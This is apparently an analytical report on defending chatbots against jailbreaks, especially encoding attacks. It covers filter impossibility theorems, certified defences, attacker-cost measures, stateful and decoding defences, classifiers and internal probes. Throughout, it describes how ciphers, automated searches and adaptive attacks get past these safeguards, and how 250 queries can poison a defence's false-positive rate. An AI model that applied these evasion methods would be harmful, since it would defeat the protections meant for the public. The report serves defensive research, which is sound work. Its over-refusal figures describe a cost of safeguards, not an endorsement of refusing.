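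In reply, Ball and colleagues point out that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. But such cases are easy to pick out afterwards, and we can't tell from one example how many other seemingly artificial weaknesses never led to real attacks. A better reply is that the gap in computing power exists in real products. Quanta Magazine describes follow-up work by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots in 2025 with a simple letter substitution that the filters could not decode. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, though, a letter substitution can be decoded by a slightly more capable filter, so the companies could have closed this gap.

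The model in the proof also answers the hidden request in plain language, so a filter on the output could catch the answer without understanding the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which covers even filters with more computing power than the model. But in that proof, the harm is hidden behind a puzzle that would take the model or the filter far too long to solve, and only an imaginary judge of harm can see it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem in more general terms, notes that the filter must run in polynomial time (roughly, a practical amount of time) so that it cannot break the cryptography. That setup might describe a business plan whose bad consequences nobody can foresee, but it poorly describes a request for a recipe, because the person asking couldn't use a recipe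 that nobody can decode.

Ball and colleagues prove two stronger results for prompt filters, in which no practical filter works even if it is as powerful as the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages that only the model can read. Both results require a model that cooperates with the attacker. They give good reason to worry about someone tampering with a model during training, but in most jailbreaks, the model's developer is trying to stop the attacker.

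A filter could also rewrite each prompt before passing it to the model, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that this fails too if the message can survive the rewriting, as a good watermark would. Their result is conditional because nobody yet knows how to build a watermark that provably survives every rewriting that keeps the meaning.

#### Using a stronger filter or looking inside the model

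The main theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. This makes sense if the model itself is the danger. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, where the developer could run a second copy of the same model only to judge the conversation. An attacker might fool the copy too, and running it would be expensive, but neither problem makes the arrangement impossible.

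Two-stage checks like Anthropic's can catch an encoding that looks strange, but they would not help against the prompt in Ball and colleagues' proof. That prompt looks ordinary to the first check, which uses little compute, so it never reaches the second, which uses more. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) similarly argues that filters that can consult the model only a fixed number of times may miss properties of a prompt that only a longer computation would reveal.

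A safeguard could also look inside the model, as Anthropic's probe does. The model in the proof has to decrypt an encrypted request to act on it, so the plain request exists somewhere in the computation. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model, so their theorem is an argument for safeguards that look inside it. But nobody has proved that a probe would recognise the decrypted request.

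The puzzle also assumes that a filter can't quickly find the two primes that make up n, which looks less certain than it did in 2025. A filter that could find them could use the maker's shortcut. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of the same task. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The details are secret. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discoveries, advised people to assume that they affect anything that uses RSA, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Even if RSA were broken, the theorem would probably still hold with a different puzzle. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles based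 on another mathematical problem, which researchers hope will resist even quantum computers.

### What certified defences guarantee

Some defences are certified, meaning researchers have proved that no attack within stated limits will beat them, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Such a proof would be ideal evidence for a fix, so it matters a great deal which attacks fall within the limits.

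The clearest example is erase-and-check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues' *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It defends against attacks that add a string of gibberish to a harmful request. The defender picks a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to erase, d. An ordinary filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

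Suppose an attacker has added 15 tokens and d is 20. After 15 deletions, what remains is exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system must block the attack, whatever the gibberish was. Kumar and colleagues write the guarantee as

`E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)] for every α with |α| ≤ d`

Here P is a harmful request drawn from some set, α is the added string and |α| is its length in tokens. Each function returns 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over the set. In other words, erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of the requests with the added string as the filter catches without it.

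The defender can therefore work out the guarantee without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues' filter caught 92% of 520 plain harmful requests when it used the language model Llama 2. When it used a small classifier they had trained for the job, it caught all 120 in the test set. Those figures are also the certified rates against every possible added string of up to d tokens. This is a proven claim about a whole class of attacks, which no developer has offered for a jailbreak fix.

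However, this method can take a lot of computation. If the attacker can insert the gibberish anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions to check grows to roughly the length of the prompt times d. If the attacker can scatter single tokens throughout, it grows roughly as the length to the power of d. A prompt of 100 tokens with up to six scattered additions has more than a billion versions. On Kumar and colleagues' test prompts, which averaged about 14 tokens, the time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no deletions to 28 seconds with six. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the system judged 97% of safe prompts correctly, but wrongly flagging the other 3% is far more than a popular chatbot could tolerate.

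#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, another family of certified defences, comes from image recognition. A system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote, so a tiny change to the picture cannot alter the result. The noise is usually a small random number added to each pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this has no direct equivalent in text, because one cannot add 0.1 to a word. The paper instead uses randomized ablation, which removes random parts of the input.

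SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in N copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the model's responses. Let p be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the whole defence holds as

`Σ (N choose t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N`

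Smoothing blocks an attack when the attack fails on at least half of the copies. If p is the chance that it fails on any one copy, then with ten copies smoothing blocks it about 99.4% of the time when p = 0.8, but only about 3% of the time when p = 0.2. Smoothing therefore helps when the attack is fragile and makes things worse when it is not.

To calculate p in advance, the certificate assumes that the added string stops working as soon as k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks lose strength gradually. It assumes instead that an attack with k or more changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and uses two known types of attack to estimate how quickly success declines as more characters change. This is more realistic, but the guarantee covers only attacks as fragile as those two. *Guaranteed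 Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis for evaluating any defence in this family, and reports that its own version also works against adaptive attacks.

Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a smoothing version of the same idea, which blocks a prompt only if the filter flags most of the shortened versions. If the filter flags s versions, smoothing can certify an added string of at most

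`min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)`

tokens, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With d = 20 that is ten tokens at best, compared with 20 for erase-and-check. Erase-and-check does better because a single flagged version is enough. It can afford this because an attacker has no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful, whereas someone attacking an image classifier may want to cause errors in either direction.

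#### Why the guarantees do not cover encodings

All these certificates assume that the attack leaves the harmful request in the prompt and adds or changes a limited amount of text. An encoding replaces the whole request. For example, deleting characters from "Ufb jt bu gpvs." can never produce "Tea is at four." Erase-and-check's proof requires one of the shortened versions to be the original request, so it doesn't apply to encoded requests.

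Smoothing fails for a different reason. Changing a few letters of an encoded message puts a few typos in the decoded message, and a capable model can usually still understand it. Most of the altered copies would still work as jailbreaks, so p would be low and the formula would guarantee very little.

A defender could write a certificate for a particular family of encodings. There are 25 ways to shift the alphabet, so a system could undo each of them and run the filter on all 25 results as well as on the original. If the filter flags a plain request, the system is then certain to flag every shifted version of it, by the same reasoning as in erase-and-check. The system could easily add Base64 and other published standards to its list, though this would cause more false alarms. But to cover all letter substitutions, it would have to undo 4 × 10²⁶ tables for each prompt, and here the 13 billion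 years would be a real obstacle. A filter that recognises unfamiliar encodings might still stop most of them, but a developer would have to show that by testing it.

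## The view that robustness can be measured as the attacker's cost

Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) all expect people to keep finding jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model built with deep learning, which includes every current chatbot. OpenAI aims to make an attacker "spend considerable time and effort" to find one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. If somebody can always jailbreak a model, testers can't judge a safeguard by whether a jailbreak exists. But the time and effort needed to find one vary a great deal, and testers can measure them before and after a fix.

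Safes are rated by how long they resist attack. A safe earns a TL-30 rating if it withstands 30 minutes of work by skilled testers with common tools. A safe that can eventually be opened is still useful if it holds until a guard arrives, so the rating is only useful together with an alarm. Supporters of the cost view likewise want attacks to be slow, expensive and easy to notice.

Even a modest delay deters some people. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a weapon. 900 of them would give up within an hour, another 90 would give up within a week, and ten would keep trying for months. Raising the time to a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours stops the 900, but the 100 who remain are probably the most dangerous.

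A delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers getting practical use of it. But instead of jailbreaking the best model, attackers can wait for a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and cheaply strip out its safeguards. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a safeguard that takes three years to break delays attackers little longer than one that takes seven months.

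### Several layers and a safety margin

Defence in depth makes attacks take more work, partly because an outsider usually can't tell which layer blocked a prompt. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to try to keep the layers from missing the same attacks. For some high-risk uses, it also monitors Astra's internal activity. If the activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI can set stricter limits on accounts that keep triggering these checks, or ban them.

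OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help to cause severe harm. Each request is another chance to catch them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses for this. After each of Claude's replies, the monitor prompts Claude to briefly assess whether the conversation was safe. On Fable 5, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 78% of potentially harmful ones and 94% of those that most needed human review.

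If every harmful conversation had an independent 78% chance of being caught, someone who needed five of them would escape notice about once in 2,000 tries. The true odds of escape are surely higher, since a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger classifier to decide which conversations were harmful, so the 78% leaves out any attack that got past both.

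This kind of monitor has an advantage against encodings because the model that answered the request also assesses it, so it should be able to read any code the conversation used. But a jailbreak that got the model to answer may also make it classify the answer as harmless.

Anthropic's safety margin protects against small classifier errors. Suppose a classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets a threshold above which requests are blocked. If the threshold is well below the scores of dangerous requests, a disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score slightly won't get it through.

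Suppose a company receives a million requests a day. A hundred are dangerous, with scores spread evenly from 80 to 100. Among the harmless requests, 500 score in the 70s, 2,000 in the 60s and 6,000 in the 50s, mostly from chemists and security engineers, and the rest score lower. A weak jailbreak lowers a dangerous request's score by 15 points, and a strong one by 30.

| Blocking starts at | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests that get through with the weak jailbreak | Dangerous requests that get through with the strong jailbreak |
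|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| 70 | 500 | 25 | 100 |
| 60 | 2,500 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 8,500 | 0 | 0 |

A 20-point margin stops the weak jailbreak completely, with a false positive rate of 0.25%. Stopping the strong one as well takes a 30-point margin, which raises the rate to 0.85%. Each extra ten points adds more false positives than the last because harmless requests become more common as the score falls.

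The margin may do nothing against an encoding attack. If the classifier can't decode a request, its score depends little on how dangerous the request is, and an encoded recipe for a nerve agent might get the same score as an encoded poem. Widening the margin would then block more of chemists' legitimate requests without stopping the attacker, unless the classifier treats unreadable text as suspicious.

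#### What the margin costs in practice

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than Fable 5. It says the new safeguards still cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Most people are affected little. SecurityWeek reported from early data that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to a weaker model. Security engineers are affected more. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tests as the older Opus 4.8, because its classifiers kept routing the work to that model.

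OpenAI's figures show how much defensive work a margin can block. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders. A company can set a wider margin for the public without blocking as much of this work if it has a good way to exempt trusted users.

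SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested for OpenAI how often two models refused harmful and harmless requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly halved the share of harmful requests that got an answer. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If harmless biology questions outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, and real questions resemble the test questions, Astra would refuse about 2,200 more harmless questions for each additional harmful one it stopped. Those extra refusals could still be justified if the harm is a pandemic.

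Developers can also narrow the margin in one area and keep it in another. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the August 2026 update greatly reduced Fable 5's biology blocks but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help attackers.

### How long experts take

UK AISI measures the attacker's cost as the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak counts only if it reliably extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The first row below comes from the institute's report, and Davies gave the other two in the December 2025 talk.

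| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is the best evidence that safeguards can improve. UK AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training and classifiers, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. It attributes the differences between companies mainly to spending, and Davies also credited spending for the large gains. Biology is better protected than other areas partly because companies have built classifiers for it. It may also be easier to protect, since a classifier can block more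 requests without annoying many people when a field has few honest uses.

Open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break, according to the summary of Davies' talk. Users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

However, part of the 40-fold increase may be because the second company had blocked publicly known attacks. The testers broke the first system with a public attack but had to invent a new one for the second. If they had needed to invent an attack on the first system too, they would probably have taken longer than ten minutes. Blocking public attacks is still useful against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet.

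These measurements are also from 2025. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released in 2026, some of them within hours.

#### Who is searching

How long a search takes depends heavily on who is searching. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, who have also had help that no outside attacker gets. When they tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some layers of safeguards and some enforcement so that they could study the other layers separately. The same experts would probably have needed more time as ordinary customers, who don't get this help and risk losing their accounts.

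A search that succeeds in seven hours shows only that the easiest attack takes at most that long for people with those skills and that access. Somebody else may know a trick that works in five minutes. A developer who says a fix has made attacks harder is therefore making a claim about the easiest attack still available. Testers can disprove that claim by finding an easy attack, but if they find only a hard one, they can't rule out that an easier one exists.

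A fair comparison of old and new safeguards would also need different testers for each. A team that has already broken the old version knows the system, which could make it faster on the new one, but it may have used up its best ideas. Three teams might break the old version in 2, 5 and 30 hours, and three others might break the new one in 4, 9 and 25. The median time would then nearly double, from 5 hours to 9, but the average would barely change, from 12.3 to 12.7. With so few teams, even the increase in the median could be luck. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones.

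Finding a jailbreak also takes much more effort than using one. A universal jailbreak can be shared as text, so other people can use it without repeating the search. If one expert spends seven hours finding it and 1,000 people use it, the search took about 25 seconds per user. A developer can reduce its value by noticing and fixing it quickly, so how long a jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it takes to find. An encoding attack that no defensive layer can read may be both easy to share and hard to notice.

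### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tests its models against a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models that it had instructed to jailbreak GPT models. It runs the test without classifiers or other safeguards outside the model. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
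| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 37 tries on average to get one answer from Astra on high-risk biology, compared with just over one from Sol. On cyber, the average rises only from about 2.4 tries for Sol to 12 for Astra. These are large improvements, but they exaggerate the difference between the models, because OpenAI's attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models and an attacker today would target Astra. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had not used in training, but neither attacker was responding to Astra's answers in this test.

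A second test comes closer to measuring the attacker's cost. Automated attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its replies. When they are allowed n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Plotting the results as n rises shows how much each extra attempt helps the attacker. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI describes as "quite different" from those used in training. This is better evidence of general robustness than the results on fixed prompts, although it covers only the model and not the layers around it.

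### When the search is automatic

OpenAI also used automated searches to attack Astra with all its safeguards on. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 23 years. That figure covers the computing for Astra's replies but not for the attacking models. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks the searches found or how much computing each took, so the total indicates how extensively OpenAI searched but not how much computing it takes to find a jailbreak.

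The searchers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find. OpenAI also says that its newer attacking models get more out of the same computing. This is a problem for any fixed measure of the attacker's cost. If the attacking software becomes ten times as efficient, breaking unchanged safeguards takes a tenth of the computing.

Automation can also make expert hours irrelevant. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack by Davies and colleagues, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A later test allowed it up to 250,000 queries for each harmful request. At a tenth of a cent per query, the queries for one request would cost at most $250, far less than seven hours of an expert's time. An attacker would still need the skill to build the software unless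 somebody had already shared it.

A developer could therefore measure the attacker's cost in queries or dollars instead of hours, and repeat the measurement whenever attacking software improves. Cost is still a usable measure after this change, but a claim such as "it takes experts seven hours" needs a date. Davies similarly said in the talk that each time defenders make progress, attackers come up with more sophisticated methods.

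### Watching for patterns across many queries

An automated search is cheap, but it is also conspicuous. Very few honest users send thousands of slight variations on one request. Most classifiers can't take advantage of this because they judge each query or conversation separately. The proposed reply is to give them a memory. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, write the difference as

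`without memory: C(x_t)`

`with memory: C_s(x_t, S_(t−1)), then S_t = U(S_(t−1), x_t)`

Here x_t is the latest query, S is the record of earlier ones and U is the rule for updating that record. Both classifiers return 1 to block the query and 0 to allow it.

In the tested version, a classifier first judges each query by itself. Another model turns the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then groups similar queries. Once a group has five members, a language model reads a sample and decides whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If it does, the system blocks every later query that lands in the group. This works across all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker by itself.

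Sabolić and colleagues tried two standard automated searches on 35 harmful requests. Against the first classifier alone, Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded on 77% of them and an older method on 80%. Adding the memory cut these rates to 0% and 9%. The searches rely on feedback about which small changes help, and they get none after the system blocks a whole group.

They then adapted the attacks to the defence, which has to group related queries and recognise a bad group. The adapted attacks defeated each of these steps, with success rates between 97% and 100%. An attacker who had to guess which embedding model the defence used still succeeded at least 89% of the time. A second defence, which grouped queries by several features at once, also stopped the standard Boundary Point search completely, but an adapted version succeeded on 94% of requests.

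Measured by the effort an attack takes, the defence did achieve something. It stopped people who run published software without changing it, and other attackers had to learn how the defence works and build a substitute to practise on. But attackers don't have to repeat that work for every attack, and they can share the result.

The memory also causes false positives, because honest people often ask similar questions. The defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the first classifier alone. Attackers can deliberately make this worse. With 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, Sabolić and colleagues got the defence to block whole groups of ordinary questions, which raised its false positive rate by another 5.2 percentage points. A company might have to switch off a defence that blocked so many of its customers' harmless queries.

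Real systems could do better than the defences in the test, which used general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas large developers train classifiers for the job. The defences also had no information about accounts, which a company can use to spot a new customer who sends 10,000 queries overnight. And the test counted an attack as successful once the defence let the request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. Sabolić and colleagues still call such defences promising. Their attacks exploit the way these defences group queries by similarity, so a defence that links queries differently might not have the same weaknesses.

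Encodings could also be a problem for this system, because it groups queries by meaning and needs an embedding model that can process them. If an attacker used a different code for each query and the embedding model couldn't decode any of them, the system might never group the queries together.

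## Whether defences can stop encodings they have not seen

The claim that encoding attacks have no known solution could mean that no defence comes with a guarantee, that none has held against attackers who adapted to it, or that none works at all. The security experts who told reporters in June 2026 that they knew of no technical fix were talking about jailbreaks in general, and meant that every current model can be jailbroken. Anthropic wrote something similar when it introduced its second generation of classifiers in January 2026: "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses". Neither statement means that no defence works at all.

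The certified defences published so far do not cover encodings, so nobody has a guarantee against them. But almost nothing in computer security comes with a guarantee of this kind, so we learn little about encodings in particular from its absence.

The claim that nothing works is false, since Sharma and colleagues' classifiers stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that got past refusal training alone.

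It is harder to settle whether any defence has held against adaptive attackers. The answer depends on how the defence works, how hard people tried to break it, and how many harmless requests it blocks.

### Training on many encodings

A developer who trains a classifier on known encodings hopes it will learn what they have in common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. They built the attempts by combining ciphers, translations, rewordings and published jailbreaks, and discarded any that failed even on a model without refusal training. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Some of these techniques were new, and some were designed to get around classifiers. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attempts, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions.

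This is good evidence that training carries over to unfamiliar disguises. But the figure is an average over many techniques, so a particular cipher could succeed far more than 5% of the time. The researchers also wrote the attempts in advance, so nobody adjusted them in response to what the classifiers blocked.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes. The larger ones caught more attempts, and the larger input classifiers lost less of their accuracy on unfamiliar techniques. Training on more kinds of rewriting also generally improved the results.

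Attackers who could adapt their methods had already tested an earlier prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attempt, for rewards of up to $15,000, and tried encodings, role-play, text hidden in images and many other methods. The most successful of their 113 reports relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases, or on very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader, rather than on ciphers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer app, which would make it useless as a product.

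#### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged anyone to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

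Anthropic says the most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier. The others were role-play, harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals, and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model processes). The announcement doesn't say which of these the universal jailbreak used. Anthropic had trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, but some coded communication still got through.

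The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could retrain them as soon as it noticed a successful attack. However, a popular chatbot has far more than 339 users, and they have more than a week.

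### Decoding the text and checking it again

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested a defence in which a model that accepts both text and images decodes a request so that a classifier can read it. The model first copies out any text in the image, then restates the user's request in one or two plain sentences without answering it. The classifier judges the restatement, and if the restatement passes, the model answers the original request.

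They tested the defence with five freely available classifiers and two small open-weight models. They disguised each of 100 harmful requests in eleven ways. Five of the disguises rewrote the request as text (set theory, formal logic, a classical language, Base64 and computer code), and six put it in an image. They counted a request as broken if any of the eleven disguises worked:

`attack success rate = (1/|B|) × Σ max s_a(b)`

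Here B is the set of requests, and s_a(b) is 1 if disguise a gets a harmful answer to request b and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is over all eleven disguises and the sum is over all requests.

Counting a request as broken if any disguise works can give a much higher success rate than averaging across disguises. Suppose each of eleven disguises works on six requests out of 100, and no two work on the same request. The average success rate is 6%, but an attacker who tries them all breaks 66 requests. In the actual tests, the average was about a quarter of the combined rate.

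The table shows the classifier that stopped the most attacks in each arrangement. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests broken, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% / 26% | 94% / 60% |
| Classifier alone | 66% / 29% | 82% / 59% |
| Classifier with decoding | 68% / 62% | 70% / 82% |
| Classifier with decoding, also checking the text before decoding | 43% / 83% | 49% / 89% |

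Decoding worked well on images. Text-only classifiers blocked none of the requests hidden in pictures, but blocked 67–90% of them after the model had copied out the words. However, decoding made one classifier, LlamaGuard-3, worse at catching requests disguised as code. It blocked 94% of them when given the code itself but only 21% after decoding, because the plain restatement had lost whatever made the request look dangerous. Checking the text both before and after decoding reversed some of this decline, but also gave the classifiers a second chance to flag harmless requests.

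None of the 30 combinations of model, classifier and defence got the attack success rate down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. Adding another defence, which paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote, reduced the success rate to 30%, but the system still refused 84% of harmless requests.

Ordinary users would get fewer refusals than these rates suggest. The harmless requests came from a benchmark built to provoke unnecessary refusals, and even the undefended models refused 26% and 60% of them. A large company might also get lower attack success rates, because the models tested were small and did their own decoding, nobody had trained the classifiers for this arrangement, and no classifier checked the answers. The trade-off remained when the researchers tried a decoder ten times larger on nine of the disguises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that their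 results describe the combinations they tried and do not set a limit on what other decoding defences could achieve.

### Refusing text that looks encoded

A filter that refuses encoded text first has to recognise it. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, whether each input was encoded or obfuscated. It recognised almost all the requests disguised as code, but only 12–16% of those rewritten in formal logic, probably because these look like ordinary mathematics exercises.

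With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the target, using the detector to switch on a second defence cut the success rate of the code disguise from 89% to 10%. The success rate of the logic disguise fell only from 49% to 42%, because the detector rarely switched on the second defence for those attacks. When the second defence was always on, the rate fell to 13%.

The detector wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless requests, but those requests were in plain English. A ban on encoded text would most affect people whose normal work involves text that looks encoded. A web developer might paste in a page with small images stored as Base64. An administrator might need help with a security certificate, which is a long block of apparently random characters, and an analyst might upload a data file whose columns contain only product codes. Suppose 2% of a million harmless conversations a day include something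 like this. Refusing those conversations would block 20,000 a day, compared with 500 at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic achieved.

Even a classifier meant to judge a request's content can react to its format. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3 flagged 10% of a set of harmless requests in plain text and 61% when they wrapped the same requests in code. A programmer using a chatbot with this classifier would have many harmless requests refused.

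Speakers of less common languages could fare worse. A classifier that has seen very little Tigrinya may not be able to tell it from a cipher, and the same could happen with Arabic or Hindi typed in Latin letters. A programmer can often remove the encoded part and ask again, but someone who speaks only Tigrinya can't, so the rule would shut them out of the product.

A narrower rule would refuse only conversations that set up a private code, as Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to do. This would let a developer send a Base64 image, but it would still refuse some harmless conversations about cryptography lessons and puzzles. AI developers can also send conversations that contain an encoding to a better classifier, so that a false alarm leads to extra computation instead of a refusal.

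### Checking the answer

If a model decodes a question about nerve agents and answers in plain English, a classifier that checks the model's output can catch the reply. In a sample of attempts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming exercise, 14% succeeded against refusal training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

The attacker's natural response is to have the model disguise its answer as well. A classifier that is given only the answer can learn to decode Base64, but it may miss harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 695,000 attempts to attack a system with separate input and output classifiers, in which red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these worked on all eight test questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find.

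Their newer classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt, helps against such code names and against attacks that break a request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a long document. The pieces are hard to spot in the prompt, but once the model starts putting them together, the result often resembles a cipher that the classifier already detects. Red-teamers found only two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. One worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

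The newer classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. The two-stage version needed less, and its first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The table compares these systems with the final one, which also reads the model's internal activity. It shows computing use on a scale where the old pair is 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
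|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with internal probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less to run, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate. The systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

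The results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who attacked it. Nobody in the paid red-teaming programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model has to work out what an encoded request means before answering it, so a safeguard that monitors the model's internal activity might detect that the request is harmful.

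At each token, the probe in Anthropic's system multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

`p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)`

Here, a is the list of internal numbers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word isn't enough to flag a whole conversation.

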